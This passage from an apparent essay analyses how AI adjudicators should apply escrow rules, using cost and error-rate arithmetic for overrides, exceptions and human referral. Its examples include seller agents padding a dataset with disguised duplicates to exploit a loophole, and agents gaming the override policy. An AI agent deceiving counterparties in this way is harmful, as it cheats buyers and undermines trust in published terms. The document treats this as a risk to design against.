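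This is a good answer for escrow disputes, where both parties have agreed to let published terms decide who gets the money. But it doesn't require an adjudicator to apply those terms whatever happens. Rawls accepts that some rules are only rules of thumb, and that a practice such as promising may allow certain defences, including one for extremely severe consequences. But the practice cannot allow a general defence that breaking the promise was for the best. The parties therefore have to decide which defences to write into the deal.

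### When a rule is worth writing

More detailed terms would produce fewer bad results, but they would cost more to draft. Kaplow argues that rules usually cost more to write than standards, because the drafter has to settle the details in advance. Standards usually cost more to use, because people have to work out what they require before acting, and an adjudicator has to do so again in each dispute. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can look it up cheaply.

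A rule is therefore cheaper overall when

*number of deals × saving per deal > extra cost of drafting*.

Suppose a careful definition of "valid" costs 500 dollars to draft. A seller's agent then spends 1 cent per deal checking what it has to deliver, instead of 20 cents researching what "valid" probably means. One deal in 100 ends in a dispute, which costs 10 cents to decide instead of 5 dollars. The definition saves 19 cents per deal on checking and an average of 4.9 cents on disputes, so it pays for itself after about 2,100 deals. A platform with 5,000 of these disputes a year would handle 500,000 deals, and the definition would save its users about 119,000 dollars in the first year.

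AI reduces the costs on both sides of this comparison. If models cut the cost of checking and deciding to a tenth under both the rule and the standard, the definition pays for itself after about 21,000 deals. If they also cut the cost of drafting to a tenth, the number of deals falls back to 2,100.

When a question comes up thousands of times, such as what counts as a duplicate, it is worth the platform's effort to write a detailed rule that handles both bakery branches and disguised copies. An unusual event, such as an outage that lasts for half of the delivery period, may never happen again, so leaving it to the adjudicator's judgment could take less work than writing a rule for it.

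### How accurate an override has to be

Suppose a rule gives a bad result in 5 per cent of disputes, even after careful drafting. An adjudicator with the power to override it catches 80 per cent of these errors. It also wrongly overrides a share *w* of the cases that the rule gets right. In 10,000 disputes, the rule alone makes 500 errors. The adjudicator corrects 400 of them and adds 9,500 × *w* errors of its own. If both kinds of error cost the same, the power to override helps only when

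*9,500 × w < 400*,

which means that *w* must be below about 4.2 per cent. At 2 per cent, the total falls from 500 errors to 290. At 10 per cent, it rises to 1,050.

An adjudicator could easily exceed 4.2 per cent, because nearly every dispute has a loser with a reason to ask for an exception, and in 95 per cent of disputes the exception should be refused. The models in Epstein's wargame study changed more than 13 per cent of outcomes just by judging freely a second time.

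The limit changes when the two kinds of error have different costs. If *B* is the cost of leaving a bad result in place and *W* is the cost of a wrongful override, the condition becomes

*w < (0.05 × 0.80 × B) / (0.95 × W)*.

A wrongful override may do five times as much damage as leaving a bad result in place, because it also makes other traders doubt the published terms. In that case, the adjudicator can wrongly override at most 0.84 per cent of the cases the rule gets right. If leaving a bad result in place instead does ten times as much damage as a wrongful override, the limit rises to about 42 per cent. The case for an override is therefore much stronger when a rigid ruling could bankrupt someone than when it would cost them 40 dollars.

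A platform may not know how often its rule gives the wrong result or what share of those errors its adjudicator catches, but it can test the power to override without either figure. At the 4.2 per cent limit, the adjudicator makes about 400 correct overrides and 400 wrong ones. So if the two kinds of error do equal harm, the power helps when more than half of the overrides are right, and a reviewer can check this by looking only at the overrides. If a wrongful override does five times as much harm, more than five in six have to be right.

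The platform would have to repeat this review, because agents adapt to the policy. More agents will plead hardship if doing so leads to overrides, and *w* may rise. If the adjudicator never overrides the rule, more agents will look for loopholes, and the rule's error rate may rise above 5 per cent.

### Exceptions written in advance

The parties can deal with the padded file by adding an exception: "A record made by copying or altering another record is not valid, whatever its customer number." The file then has only 9,700 valid records, and the buyer gets a refund. On Rawls's account, an exception like this makes the rule more specific and doesn't depart from it, so an adjudicator that applies the exception is still bound by the rule.

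Lists of exceptions can create new loopholes, because a more precise exception gives an agent a clearer idea of what to change. Suppose another term protects the bakery by allowing two records to share a customer number if their addresses differ. Without the ban on altered records, a seller's agent could pad its file by changing addresses instead of customer numbers.

A broader exception, such as "a seller may not meet these terms by deception", would cover tricks that the drafter did not foresee. The adjudicator would have to judge what counts as deception, but that is a much narrower question than what is fair. Honest sellers would lose little certainty, since most legal systems already refuse to reward fraud. This is probably the best solution for the padded file, although the buyer would still have to show that the seller's agent disguised the copies deliberately.

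The parties can also publish an exception for harsh results. If their terms limit unfairness to 10 dollars and include a way to measure it, both sides can plan around the limit, and an adjudicator that applies it is following the rules.

### An override with published reasons

The terms could state the purpose of the deal instead of listing exceptions, and let the adjudicator depart from the definition when it plainly defeats that purpose. For the dataset, the purpose might be "to give the buyer 10,000 different businesses to contact". The party asking for a departure would have to prove the facts that justify it, and the adjudicator would have to publish its reasons.

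The buyer of the padded file could point to 300 pairs of records with the same telephone number and nearly the same name. It would not have to prove deception, because the file contains only 9,700 businesses whatever the seller's agent intended. That makes the override more useful to buyers than the exception for deception, but riskier for honest sellers. A seller whose supplier had merged two databases might check the same file against the published definition, deliver it in good faith, and still lose 40 dollars. If the escrow contract can split the money, the terms could limit the override to a proportionate refund, so that the seller would keep 38.80 dollars for the distinct records.

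Published reasons would let a reviewer check the 300 pairs and calculate what share of the overrides were justified. The terms could then suspend the override power automatically if that share fell below half, or below a higher threshold if the stakes require one.

### Referral to a human

A model could also apply the rule but, when the result looks wrong, hold the payment and refer the case to a person. The model's mistakes would then be less harmful, because an unnecessary referral adds a delay and a fee but does not produce a wrong ruling. Suppose the model refers 80 per cent of the 500 bad results and 10 per cent of the 9,500 good ones. At 50 dollars per review, the 1,350 referrals cost 67,500 dollars. If one deal in 100 leads to a dispute, that is less than 7 cents per deal.

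The result still depends on the reviewer. In Klerman and Spamann's experiment, experienced judges followed a clear rule only about 77 per cent of the time, so a human with a free choice might wrongly override far more than 4.2 per cent of good results. Asking the reviewer a narrow question would reduce that risk. For the padded file, the platform could ask whether the 300 suspicious records describe separate businesses, which a few telephone calls might settle, and then apply the terms to decide who gets the money.

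Referral also gives power to whoever decides which cases to refer, as one would expect from Markou's argument. If a platform sets its model to refer only results that hurt buyers, even a fair reviewer will correct only the errors that hurt buyers, because the reviewer never sees the others. The published rules should therefore include the criteria for referral, and a reviewer should also see a random sample of the cases the model did not refer.

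### Changing the rule for later deals

The strictest alternative is to pay the seller of the padded file and rewrite the definition for future deals. The adjudicator remains a judge in Rawls's sense, and the platform acts as the legislator. Everyone who relied on the old text gets the result it specified, and later sellers can read the new text before they agree to it.

However, the buyer who exposes the loophole loses 40 dollars, and any agent that finds a new loophole can profit from it until the platform responds. Suppose 100 sellers an hour use the same trick. Buyers lose 96,000 dollars if the platform takes a day to publish a new definition, or about 680 dollars if it suspends the template within ten minutes. Deals already agreed but not completed would add to both figures, because the old definition still governs them.

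The platform could repay these buyers from a small charge on every deal. Sellers would keep what the published terms gave them, and no single buyer would have to pay for the drafter's mistake. If the platform had to cover part of the cost itself, it would also have a reason to test each new template by having its own agents try to get worthless files past it before any seller does.
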